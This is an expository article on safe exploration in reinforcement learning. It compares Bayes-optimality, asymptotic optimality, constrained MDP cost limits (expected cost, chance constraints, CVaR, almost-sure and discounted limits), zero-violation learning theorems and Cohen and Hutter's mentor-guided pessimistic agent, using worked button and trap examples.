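If the machine is the better one, the agent still has a 9 per cent chance of giving up on it because of bad luck. It then never pulls again, so it gets no further evidence about the machine, and its value stays 0.1 below the best attainable forever. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore fails all three forms of asymptotic optimality, even though neither environment contains a trap.

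AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, is Bayes-optimal for a prior that covers all computable environments and favors those with shorter programs. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI similarly does not, in general, explore enough to be asymptotically optimal. It may stop exploring altogether. In some computable environment, trying an abandoned action once more would lead to heaven, but AIXI may give that environment too little weight to try the action again.

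Giving up can be an advantage when experiments are dangerous. Suppose each pull also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent, after which every reward is 0. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep returning to the machine, because stopping permanently after any finite run of bad luck would leave it short of the optimal value in the better environment. The machine therefore eventually destroys it in both environments, with probability 1. The Bayes-optimal agent becomes more cautious than before and gives up once failures outnumber successes by three. If the machine is the worse one, the agent's chance of being destroyed before it gives up is about 1.5 per cent.

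If the machine is the better one, however, the Bayes-optimal agent gives up in time in only about 29 per cent of runs. In the rest, it keeps pulling until the machine destroys it. Continuing is optimal by the agent's own criterion, because each pull gains 0.1 in expected reward and risks about 0.05 in discounted future reward, and destruction takes a thousand pulls on average, far beyond its effective horizon.

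With $\gamma=0.999$, each pull would risk about 0.5 in future reward to gain 0.1, so the agent would never use the machine, even if it knew the machine was the better one. The discount rate can therefore matter as much as the prior or the penalty for ruin. Bayes-optimality allows an agent to stop, but requires it to do so only when stopping gives a higher expected discounted reward.

### Why not simply adopt it?

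Cohen presented the work on asymptotic optimality in a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied by quoting the paper's remark that AIXI may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and that this seems reasonable given the theorem. He asked why the paper concluded that the field needs more theory about the "parenting" of artificial agents, rather than that it should replace asymptotic optimality with Bayes-optimality.

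Cohen answered that parenting and Bayes-optimality don't compete, because the simplest version of parenting includes a Bayes-optimal agent. But we can infer little from Bayes-optimality alone about how much an agent will explore or learn, since "it all depends on its prior". Every agent faces a trade-off between learning and staying safe. In Cohen's view, a Bayes-optimal agent handles it less badly than an asymptotically optimal one, but nothing ensures it strikes the right balance. If a trusted person can guide the agent towards situations where the trade-off is milder, its designers might as well use that help. He added that parenting was one of the paper's conclusions, but not the main one.

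This answer is good but limited. Under it, Bayes-optimality is the better of the two criteria, but the difficulty moves to the prior. Cohen distrusts the prior because almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, even if the prior must give positive weight to all computable environments.

### How a prior can justify almost anything

Leike and Hutter established this using what Leike calls a dogmatic prior. The construction starts with any ordinary prior and any computable policy $\pi$, however poor. It adds an environment that behaves as the ordinary prior predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. Once the agent does anything else, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 0.99 and the ordinary prior a weight of 0.01.

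As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both parts of the new prior predict the same observations with the same probabilities, so the weights never change. Let $v$ be the value that the ordinary prior expects from following $\pi$ from here on. By the new prior, too, following $\pi$ is worth $v$. A deviation is worth at most

$$0.99\times 0+0.01\times 1=0.01.$$

Whenever $v$ is above 0.01, then, the only Bayes-optimal action is whatever $\pi$ prescribes.

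The policy might earn 0.02 per step in a world where an agent could easily earn 1. It is optimal under the dogmatic prior even though it is terrible under the ordinary one. The agent can't discover the mistake from experience, because it never takes the actions that would reveal it. Every environment that had some weight under the ordinary prior still has a hundredth of that weight under the dogmatic one, so none has been ruled out.

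Leike concludes that any measure of optimality that depends crucially on the prior is entirely subjective. That includes a well-known definition of intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter, which scores an agent by its average performance over all computable environments, weighted toward simpler ones. Pareto optimality doesn't use a prior; a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike shows that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the criterion can't be used to choose between them. The same is true in the button example, where a policy's values in the two environments always add up to 1, so no policy can improve on another in one environment without doing worse in the other.

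AIXI's preference for short programs doesn't exclude a dogmatic prior, even if nobody would choose one on purpose. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and an odd choice of language can make the threat of hell very short to write down. One can insist on a natural programming language, but that requires a convincing account of which languages are natural.

Much milder suspicions can also paralyse an agent. Kosoy calls this "Bayesian paranoia" and gives the example of an agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell. It never lifts the arm, so it never learns otherwise. Suppose the agent's value is 0.8, and free use of the arm would raise it to 0.9. The agent won't lift the arm if it gives hell a probability above about 11 per cent. If free use of the arm would raise the value only to 0.801, a probability of a little over one in a thousand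 is enough to stop it.

The opposite mistake is just as hard to correct. An agent that is too confident that the button is safe presses it and learns the truth too late to use it. In ordinary learning problems, a bad prior mostly slows learning, because the evidence eventually outweighs it. When some actions are irreversible, the prior may determine the outcome before any evidence arrives.

### Beliefs and the true environment

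A Bayes-optimal agent can honestly report that its plan has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe even when the catastrophe is certain. The reported probability is an average over possible environments, weighted by the agent's beliefs, but the outcome depends only on the environment the agent is actually in.

There is a partial bridge between the two. Let $c$ be the probability of catastrophe under the agent's policy, averaged over the prior, and let $w$ be the prior weight of the true environment. The true environment contributes its weight times its own probability of catastrophe to the average, and that contribution can't exceed $c$. So

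$$\Pr[\text{catastrophe in the true environment}]\le\frac{c}{w}.$$

If $c$ is one in a million and the agent gave the true environment a weight of 1 per cent, the real risk is at most one in ten thousand. This guarantee is useful even if the rest of the prior is inaccurate.

The bound becomes empty when $w$ is no larger than $c$. Suppose the agent gives the bad button environment a probability of one in ten million. Even with $L=499{,}999$ it presses, since the risk is below its threshold. If the bad environment is the real one, then $c$ and $w$ are both one in ten million, the bound is 1, and ruin is in fact certain. For a prior like AIXI's the weights are much smaller still. If every extra bit of program halves the weight, an environment that takes 100 bits to describe starts with about $10^{-30}$. (A pessimistic Bayesian agent, which acts on the worst of the environments it still finds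 plausible, is an attempt to do better.)

Bayes-optimality gives a designer a guarantee only to the extent that the designer trusts the prior. Regret and PAC theorems have a similar limitation, because someone has to choose the class of environments they cover. But they hold in every environment in that class, so the reader has to accept the choice of class but not a probability for each environment.

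### The cost of computing it

Even when everyone accepts the prior, finding the best policy is usually computationally infeasible, because the agent has to plan for everything it might learn and how it would respond. With two actions and two possible observations, there are already more than a trillion histories of 20 steps. An algorithm can merge many of these histories, but in general not enough to make the problem tractable. According to Kosoy, exact Bayes-optimality is intractable even for a few hypotheses that are each a small Markov decision process. The problem is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses.

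AIXI has a more serious problem, since no program can compute it. Leike proves that it isn't even limit computable, meaning no program can produce a series of guesses about AIXI's actions that is guaranteed to eventually settle on the right answer. But for any $\varepsilon > 0$, some limit computable agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's value.

Requiring an agent only to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value can remove the caution that the penalty was meant to create. For the earlier agent with $L=499{,}999$ and rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, work is worth 0.999999 and pressing is worth $1-b$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the agent may press whenever $b$ is below about 5 per cent, although the designer intended a limit of one in a million. Keeping the intended limit even roughly requires an $\varepsilon$ no larger than the probability that the designer wants to control.

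### Regret bounds or expected utility

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) updates Kosoy's 2018 research programme on the mathematics of AI alignment, which looked for agents with guarantees against regret. In the discussion of the original version, Kosoy described the panel with a heaven button and a hell button. No learnable class can contain both of the environments in that example, and Kosoy asked which assumption about the world could rule out one or both.

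One unnamed commenter saw no reason to rule out either. To this commenter, the obvious answer was to give up asymptotic optimality and maximize something like expected utility with a fixed prior, as AIXI does. The commenter considered it an advantage that this would leave learning theory behind. People avoided disaster from nuclear weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals by thinking about them, and trial and error would not have been an acceptable way to find out how dangerous they were.

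The commenter's strongest example was about posterior sampling, a method related to Thompson sampling in which the agent acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time. Suppose an agent gives a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war is beneficial, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technology for a long time. The agent would then have a 5 per cent chance of starting a war in each learning period, and a 64 per cent chance of starting at least one over 20 periods. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs would weigh the benefits of war under that hypothesis against the harms under the other 95 per cent, and would not start a war unless the hypothetical benefits were enormous.

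Kosoy answered that a suitable algorithm would presumably first discard the hypothesis that favours war. The agent's initial policy would be peaceful, and peace loses value faster if war is beneficial than if it isn't. Kosoy also meant the limit as the discount factor approaches 1, where the guarantee doesn't ignore the early steps as it would in a limit over time. Kosoy offered the reply as a conjecture, and it depends on the algorithm's details. Posterior sampling as it stands has the fault the commenter described.

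Kosoy was willing to consider algorithms that only approach Bayes-optimality, but thought this was the wrong direction for two reasons. The first was that approaching Bayes-optimality seems computationally infeasible in general, though Kosoy had no proof. For some learnable classes, an efficient algorithm can approach it as $\gamma$ goes to 1, and posterior sampling does so where there are no traps.

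The other reason was that a purely Bayesian definition doesn't explain why intelligence succeeds. Intelligent animals outcompete those that run on instinct in the actual world, but an agent that is good only on average over a very broad range of imaginary worlds needn't be good in this one. Likewise, people fear what a dangerous AI would do in this world, not in a counterfactual one.

The commenter thought that evolution could explain this. Evolution tries many priors, and many are simple, so it isn't surprising that animals ended up with one that works. But the commenter came to accept Kosoy's point that the existence of a simple prior suited to our world itself needs explaining, and that Bayesian reasoning alone can't prove that such a prior exists.

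Kosoy also suspected that some optimism is part of what we mean by rationality. Early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably knew too little physics to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world. They went ahead, and the world survived. This is weak evidence, because nobody would be around to record the other outcome. But the example does show a drawback of caution, since a prior pessimistic enough to stop every potentially ruinous experiment might have stopped most of science as well.

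The two positions are closer than they look. The commenter agreed that writing down the right prior directly is hard, and that learning theory might help people choose one. Kosoy has written elsewhere that when a prior contains traps, approximating Bayes-optimality is the only obvious natural requirement, and that the central problem is finding tractable approximations.

A reader of Cohen's post asked whether some guarantee weaker than weak asymptotic optimality could be useful without turning into expected utility maximization. Cohen didn't think there was a really good answer. The reader likewise concluded that expected utility is hard to avoid, because it comes back as soon as one asks for strategies that do well over a distribution of environments reflecting what the designer knows, and not only in the true one.

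The reader's alternative was to compare an agent only with the best strategy in a limited class, chosen so that no strategy in it can simply output the best answer. Such a class is hard to choose. A natural candidate, such as all strategies that run in polynomial time, still includes one that picks the right button by luck.

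## Limits on expected cost and limits on the probability of failure

A Bayes-optimal agent counts ruin as a very low reward, so the chance of a large gain can outweigh it. Many researchers instead set a separate limit on harm, and the agent maximizes reward among the policies that stay within that limit.

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which the standard reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Each step has a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the basic problem essentially as follows:

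$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma_c^{t}c_t\right]\le d.$$

Costs lie between 0 and 1, $d$ is the budget, and $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for costs, which may differ from the one for rewards.

Wachi and colleagues say this form is popular because costs add up exactly as rewards do. A planner can subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, solve the result as an ordinary problem, and adjust $\lambda$ until the solution just meets the budget. Harm is still penalized, but the designer no longer has to choose the penalty. Limiting the Bayes-optimal agent's risk of ruin to one in a million required a penalty of about 500,000, a figure that depended on the button's payoffs, whereas here the designer writes $d=10^{-6}$. However, the limit ignores the size of the potential gain, so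 it allows a risk just under the budget for a trivial gain and forbids one just over it for an enormous gain.

### Averages, chances and tails

Let $C$ be the total cost of a run. Researchers mostly limit it in one of these ways:

| Limit | Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$ | How unevenly the cost falls across runs |
| Chance constraint | $\Pr[C>d]\le\delta$ | How bad the exempt runs are |
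| Almost-sure constraint | $\Pr[C\le d]=1$ | Any cost up to $d$ |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Average of $C$ over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs $\le d$ | How the cost falls within those runs |

CVaR is the least familiar of these. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) recommends it for cases such as medical treatment, where the worry is about rare but severe outcomes. (Authors differ on whether $\alpha$ is the size of the tail, as here, or a confidence level, as in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024).)

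A policy with a 1 per cent chance of a cost of 100, and no cost otherwise, has the same expected cost as a policy that always costs 1. Their CVaRs differ: over the worst 5 per cent of runs, the first policy costs 20 on average and the second costs 1. If the rare cost rises from 100 to a million, the first policy's expected cost rises to 10,000 and its CVaR to 200,000. Both versions of that policy satisfy a chance constraint that allows costs above 10 in up to 5 per cent of runs, because the constraint limits how often costs exceed 10, not how large they are.

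*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a simple environment to compare a limit on average damage with a limit that every episode must meet. Going left earns a reward of 1 and does one unit of damage, and going right stops both. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the average must stay within 5, going left with probability 5/6 each time is also optimal. This policy earns the same reward on average, but about a third of its episodes do more than 5 units of damage, and one in 38 does 20 or more. The average limit allows both policies and doesn't favor the one that always stops at 5.

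### When an average is a probability

For a catastrophe that can happen only once and costs 1, the total cost is either 0 or 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}[C]=0\cdot\Pr[\text{no catastrophe}]+1\cdot\Pr[\text{catastrophe}]=\Pr[\text{catastrophe}].$$

If cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, a budget of 0.01 on expected cost is exactly a 1 per cent limit on the probability of catastrophe. The objection that averages hide rare disasters doesn't apply here, because every catastrophe has the same cost. A limit on CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs, also reduces to a limit on probability. If the catastrophe has probability $p$ and $p$ is at most $\alpha$, CVaR is $p/\alpha$, so keeping the CVaR of the worst 5 per cent below 0.2 means keeping $p$ below 1 per cent.

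A limit on expected cost sets a fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe only if the model counts the cost once, when the catastrophe happens. A common alternative, which Wachi and colleagues call a state constraint, adds a cost for every step in an unsafe state. If that cost is 1 per step, an agent that falls into a trap at the start of a 1,000-step run incurs a cost of 1,000, while one that falls in at the last step incurs a cost of 1. Limiting expected cost to 0.01 then limits the probability of catastrophe to one in 100,000 if it happens at the start and one in 100 if it happens at the end. Regret also depends on when the catastrophe happens, since it measures a catastrophe by how long the agent spends in it.

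If $N$ is the number of unsafe steps in a run, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr[N\ge 1]\le\mathbb{E}[N].$$

A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps per run also limits the probability of any failure, because each run with a failure has at least one unsafe step, so the average number can't be smaller than the share of such runs. The reverse doesn't hold. If 1 per cent of runs contain a thousand collisions each and the rest contain none, the probability of a collision is 0.01 but the expected number is 10.

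Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that the expected count is a conservative substitute for the probability. They report that solving for the probability directly is quite difficult and that most earlier work relied on approximations or extra assumptions. The substitute is safe but can be stricter than necessary. If crossing a hazardous area takes ten steps, a 1 per cent chance of entering it gives an expected count of 0.1. An agent whose expected count is limited to 0.01 has to cut that chance to 0.1 per cent, and may give up a good deal of reward to do so.

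Some recent methods limit the probability of failure directly instead of substituting a limit on expected cost. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) label each simulated run by whether the robot stayed safe throughout, and adjust the policy to keep the share of safe runs above a threshold. They used this approach to train a humanoid robot's movements and to fly a small drone between waypoints without collisions. They note that a limit on a suitably chosen expected cost can imply the limit on probability, but the two are not equivalent.

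With a budget of exactly zero, the differences between the two kinds of limit disappear. Costs can't be negative, so if the expected cost is zero, the probability of a run with a positive cost must also be zero, which makes the expected-cost limit an almost-sure one. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a zero budget. But if the model includes rare equipment failures, there may be no policy that meets this budget.

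### Discounted ruin

A limit on discounted cost can permit guaranteed ruin if the ruin comes late enough. With $\gamma_c=0.95$, a cost of 1 at step 100 counts as about 0.006, so an agent that is sure to destroy itself at that step is within a limit of 0.01.

An almost-sure constraint doesn't help if it also discounts. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn a limit on the total into a limit at each step by keeping track of the remaining budget $\eta_t$, which starts at $d$ and then follows

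$$\eta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t-c_t}{\gamma_c}.$$

At each step the agent may incur any cost up to its budget $\eta_t$. Dividing by $\gamma_c$ makes an unused budget grow, here by about 5 per cent per step. A budget of 0.01 grows to 1 after 90 harmless steps, and from then on the agent can cause one complete catastrophe without exceeding its budget.

In the button example, let a press cost 1 in the bad environment and nothing in the good one. The discounted limit is then

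$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}q_n\gamma_c^n\le 0.01.$$

The limit allows the agent to press at once with probability 1 per cent, or to work for 90 steps and then press with certainty. If rewards, like costs, have a discount factor of 0.95, both policies gain about 0.005 in the good environment. If rewards instead have a discount factor of 0.99, pressing later gains about 0.20, forty times as much as pressing at once. An agent that maximizes reward in the good environment under this limit therefore waits about 90 steps and then presses with certainty.

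The designer can fix this by setting the discount factor to 1 for the cost, which has its own discount factor. One reason for discounting is to keep an infinite sum finite, but that isn't necessary here because a cost of 1 that occurs at most once totals at most 1.

### One step or a whole lifetime

Limits on risk also differ in the period they cover. An agent that runs a risk of 1 in 10,000 at each of 10,000 steps has a chance of ruin of

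$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 63\text{ per cent}.$$

Some per-step limits apply to the risk of disaster at each step given that the agent has survived so far. Others apply to the probability, as seen from the start, that the disaster happens at that step. The total risk can be higher under the second kind, because 10,000 risks of 1 in 10,000 can add up to certainty.

Keeping the risk of failure at each step below one in a million is enough to keep the lifetime risk below 1 per cent over 10,000 steps. Any constant risk eventually leads to failure, so if nobody knows how long the agent will run, the limit can shrink over time. A limit of $\delta/(t(t+1))$ at step $t$ adds up to $\delta$ over an infinite run. With $\delta=0.01$, it allows a risk of 0.5 per cent at the first step and about one in a hundred million at the thousandth.

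Some guarantees control only the average risk per step. Barman and colleagues bound regret for the geometric mean of payoffs, but Plaut and colleagues point out that in their own setting this earlier result would make only the average chance of catastrophe go to zero, not the total chance. Suppose an agent that runs for $T$ steps takes a risk of $1/\sqrt T$ at each step. The average risk goes to zero as $T$ grows, but for $T=10{,}000$ it is still 1 per cent per step, and the chance of surviving the whole run is about $2\times10^{-44}$.

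### Harm during learning, and credit for later caution

A limit may apply while the agent learns or only to its final policy. Wachi and colleagues sort published algorithms by this distinction in their survey. Algorithms that limit the expected total cost typically aim for safety only after learning has converged, and the survey lists no guarantee at any stage for several of the best-known ones. Algorithms with limits at each step more often guarantee safety during training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires its constraints to hold with certainty even during training, and associates the strictest versions with planetary exploration and healthcare.

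A limit on the final policy alone, like a PAC guarantee for the returned policy, permits any number of crashes during training. Those crashes do no harm in a simulator, and they can't happen if the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, because it doesn't act until it has finished learning. Wachi and colleagues consider learning from recorded data promising where there is enough of it, although someone had to act in the environment to produce the data.

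The average cost during training can be low even if the agent causes a rare disaster. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* includes a cost rate, the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. If destroying a building counts as a cost of 1, a robot that does so once in a million steps and incurs no other cost has a cost rate of one in a million.

Some guarantees also let later caution make up for earlier harm. Suppose each episode has a budget of 0.01. An agent causes a certain accident in the first episode, at a cost of 1, and then runs 99 episodes with no risk at all. It is 0.99 over budget in the first episode and 0.01 under budget in each of the others, so its total excess is zero. To prevent this, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, count only the overshoot:

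$$\text{Violation}(\pi)=\max\{0,\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[C]-d\}.$$

By this measure, the same agent has a violation of 0.99 that later episodes can't cancel.

Whether low costs can acceptably offset high ones depends on the kind of cost. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone's battery. High energy use for a short time is tolerable as long as the battery doesn't run out, so a limit at every moment would be too strict. Low energy use at other times can make up for a burst of speed. Offsetting isn't acceptable if the drone kills a bystander, because careful flights don't make up for a death.

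### What delta covers

Theorems about constraints often contain two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is the accident risk $p$ that the limit allows in each episode, and the other is the chance $\delta$ that the guarantee itself fails. A typical theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent runs has an accident risk of at most $p$. Over $K$ episodes, this gives

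$$\Pr[\text{at least one accident}]\le\delta+Kp.$$

A designer who wants a lifetime guarantee has to make both $\delta$ and $p$ small. For a 1 per cent limit over a thousand episodes, $\delta=0.005$ and $p=0.000005$ would be enough. With $p=0.001$, a policy right at the limit has a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident over those episodes, even if $\delta$ is zero.

A high-probability regret bound does not limit regret in the runs where it fails, so Dann and colleagues could combine such a bound with linear expected regret.

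A smaller $\delta$ usually costs little extra data, because the amount needed often grows only in proportion to $\log(1/\delta)$, as in many PAC bounds. A smaller $p$ is much more expensive. Suppose a laboratory tests a fixed policy and wants to conclude, with confidence $1-\delta$, that its risk per trial is below $p$. It needs about

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

trials without a single failure. For $p=10^{-6}$, this is about 3 million trials with $\delta=0.05$ and 14 million with $\delta=10^{-6}$. For $p=10^{-3}$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 3,000 are enough.

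These trials also have to be safe to run. If the true risk is one in a thousand, the laboratory should expect a failure after about a thousand trials, and if that failure is a catastrophe, the testing has caused the harm it was meant to prevent. The formula for $n$ does not include the harm done by failures during testing, so it is the same for a simulator and a nuclear power station.

For the robot training by Mestres and colleagues, estimating the collision probability to within 0.01 with $\delta=0.05$ requires nearly 90,000 trial runs before each policy update, and estimating how that probability changes with the policy takes more. A policy at a 1 per cent collision limit would crash in nearly 900 of the runs used for the first estimate. Reducing $\delta$ to one in a million multiplies the required number of runs by about 3.5, while reducing the margin of error to 0.001 multiplies it by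 a hundred.

In their theorem, $\delta$ also applies to a single update, and the chances of failure add up over training. With $\delta=0.05$, they sum to 1 after 20 updates, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. They trained their robots in simulation before moving the policies to real hardware. They acknowledge that the practical version doesn't meet all the theory's assumptions.

### The button under a constraint

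The agent can't distinguish the two button environments before it presses, so its probability of ever pressing is the same in both. In the bad one, this is also its probability of ruin. If the lifetime probability of ruin is limited to $\delta$ in every environment, the agent may press with probability at most $\delta$. A PAC bound instead requires it to press with probability at least $1-\delta$. No agent can satisfy both for any $\delta$ below one half, and a smaller $\delta$ makes ruin more likely under the PAC bound but less likely under the lifetime limit.

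The details of the constraint matter a great deal, however:

| Limit on ruin | Highest allowed probability of ruin in the bad environment |
|---|---|
| Never, with probability 1 | 0 |
| At most 0.01 over the agent's lifetime | 0.01 |
| Expected once-only cost of at most 0.01, undiscounted | 0.01 |
| CVaR of at most 0.2 over the worst 5 per cent of runs, undiscounted | 0.01 |
| Expected cost of at most 0.01, discounted at 0.95 | 1, if the agent first works for 90 steps |
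| At most 0.01 at each step, given survival so far | 1, over an infinite run |
| At most 0.01 on average, over a prior with weight 0.01 on the bad environment | 1, at the first step |

In the last row, the agent assigns the bad environment a probability of 1 per cent. Pressing ruins the agent only in that environment, so its average risk is 1 per cent and it may press at once. If it gave the two environments equal weight, it could press with probability at most 2 per cent.

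The strict version applies the lifetime limit in every environment, but this restricts the agent's value in the good environment to at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\delta$. With $\delta=0.01$, that is 0.505, while the best attainable value is 1, so the regret is at least 99 per cent of what it would be if the agent never pressed.

A limit also allows the agent to take any risk within it. If the agent maximizes reward in the good environment, a higher chance of pressing increases its expected reward, so it presses at the first step with probability exactly $\delta$. A designer may have written "1 per cent" because no machine can be perfectly reliable, but the agent would still use the whole 1 per cent for a deliberate gamble.

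In some classes of environments, no agent can meet the limit. In the heaven and hell example, every policy has at least an even chance of going to hell in one of the two environments. Very wide classes have the same problem. If a class includes one environment where a thousand steps of ordinary work lead to ruin and another where stopping does, no policy is safe in both. To guarantee safety from the first step, the designer has to supply some knowledge about what is safe.

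### Learning with zero violations

Several recent theorems guarantee that an agent stays within its limit in every episode, including the early ones. They assume that a safe policy is known at the start.

Kitamura and colleagues prove such a result for environments that may have a huge number of states, as long as a known list of features determines how each action changes the situation. Their agent is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety. In principle, it looks for policies that would meet the limit even if its data were misleading, and chooses the one with the highest plausible reward. At first, no policy may pass this safety test, so the agent runs the known safe policy and collects data. Kitamura and colleagues show that the number of episodes it spends this way grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never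 exceeds the limit, and its regret after $K$ episodes grows like $\sqrt K$.

The known policy has to be strictly safe, meaning it stays within the limit by some margin. If the limit is a 1 per cent risk and the known policy has a risk of 0.4 per cent, the agent has 0.6 percentage points available for behaviour it is less sure about. Without a margin, the agent would have no room to explore. The main term of the regret bound is inversely proportional to the margin, so halving the margin doubles that term.

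Li and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for agents with several objectives, such as speed and energy use. If the agent can't confirm that a new policy meets the limit, it chooses randomly between the new policy and the safe one at the start of the episode, with the probabilities set to keep the combined risk within the limit. Suppose the limit is a 10 per cent risk, the safe policy has no risk, and the new policy's risk could be as high as 50 per cent. The agent then runs the safe policy with probability 80 per cent and the new one with probability 20 per cent, so the combined risk is at most 10 per cent.

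This meets the limit on expected cost, but in one episode out of five the agent follows a policy that may have a 50 per cent chance of an accident. In the first episode, this untested policy picks its actions at random. "Zero violation" means that the agent's expected cost, averaged over the random choice of policy, is always within the budget. If the budget allows a 1 per cent risk of an accident per episode, an agent with zero violations can still have an average of ten accidents in a thousand episodes.

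Plaut and colleagues identify three strong assumptions behind two earlier results of this kind: the agent knows a strictly safe policy from the start, something periodically resets it, and it observes the safety costs. The first is often reasonable. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest a cautious, rule-based controller that obeys strict speed limits and puts avoiding collisions first. They also weaken the assumption. If the agent knows the policy but not its costs, it can estimate them by running the policy repeatedly, and the guarantee of zero violation still holds. If it knows neither, they can only guarantee that the total violation stays below a constant, however many episodes there are. That is a good result for small overruns, but the guarantee can hold even if there is a catastrophe, because a single catastrophe also adds only a constant to the total.

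Costs are harder to observe when they are catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues point out that in the real world we see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. An agent can learn about battery use from every flight, but almost nothing about a rare disaster from flights on which nothing went wrong. Kitamura and colleagues partly avoid this problem by assuming that the agent already knows how safe each action is in each state and has to learn only which states its actions lead to.

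How well a daily limit on risk protects the agent depends on whether the button resets. Suppose again that it resets every morning, this time with a limit of a 1 per cent risk of ruin per day. Each morning, the agent can choose at random, with a 1 per cent chance of pressing the button and a 99 per cent chance of doing ordinary work, which is known to be safe. Within a year, there is a 97 per cent chance that it has pressed the button and found out which environment it is in. If it is in the bad environment, it loses one day and goes back to work. If the press is permanent, an agent that chooses the same way still meets the limit every morning, but in the bad environment it has a 97 per cent chance of being permanently ruined by the end of the year.

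## Lifetime guarantees that rely on a mentor or a safety filter

A lifetime guarantee limits the probability of catastrophe over the agent's whole run, including while it is still learning. An agent with a safe routine can meet this limit by never doing anything else, but then it learns nothing. An agent that learns only from its own trials can't meet the limit and also perform well in every environment. In pairs of environments like heaven and hell, the best action in one is catastrophic in the other, and the agent can't tell which environment it is in without trying. Theorems that combine safety with learning therefore assume that either a mentor sometimes acts in the agent's place or a safety filter checks every action and replaces the dangerous ones.

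### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that judges each plan by its worst plausible outcome. Like a Bayes-optimal agent, it starts with a prior over environments and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it collects environments, from most to least probable, until their total posterior probability exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments.

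Suppose this agent faces the button and gives the bad environment a probability of one in ten million. With $\beta=0.95$ it presses at once, because the good environment alone covers 95 per cent of its belief. With $\beta=1-10^{-8}$, it must also consider the bad environment. Pressing then has a worst-case value of 0 and working has a worst-case value of 1/2, so the agent works.

An agent this cautious would hardly explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. Before each action, the agent draws one environment and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that environment. If this value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case value is zero.

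Let $\mu$ be the true environment, $w(\mu)$ its prior weight, and $E$ any event that has not yet happened, such as a fire in the laboratory. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for some constant $c_E>0$,

$$\Pr[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}]\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

The bound covers the whole run, from the first step. If the mentor never causes $E$, then with at least this probability $E$ never happens. The bound holds if some program could recognize $E$ from the history within certain limits on time and memory, and the agent's prior includes every environment a program can simulate within matching limits. The designer doesn't have to define $E$ or even think of it.

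### An environment in which the event ends all reward

The proof uses an imagined environment $\mu_E$, which behaves exactly like the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 from then on. The constant $c_E$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$. The Try Everything lemma did the opposite, using an environment in which one more attempt brings maximal reward.

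Until $E$ happens, the two environments assign the same probability to every observation, so the ratio of their weights stays at $c_E$. If the weight of $\mu_E$ is above $1-\beta$, the agent can't leave it out of the worst-case set, because the other environments have a total weight of less than $\beta$. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent picks an action with a higher worst-case value, or calls the mentor if there isn't one.

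The agent can therefore cause $E$ only if the weight of $\mu_E$ falls to $1-\beta$ or below, which requires the weight of the true environment to fall by the same factor. Misleading observations can cause such a fall, but the probability that the true environment's weight ever falls to $1/c$ of its initial value is at most $1/c$.

For example, if $c_E$ and $w(\mu)$ are both 0.001, $\mu_E$ starts with a weight of $10^{-6}$. With probability at least 99 per cent, that weight never falls a hundredfold, to $10^{-8}$, before $E$ happens. A designer who wants a failure bound of 1 per cent therefore needs $1-\beta=10^{-8}$, which means the agent has to consider the worst case over environments that cover all but $10^{-8}$ of its belief.

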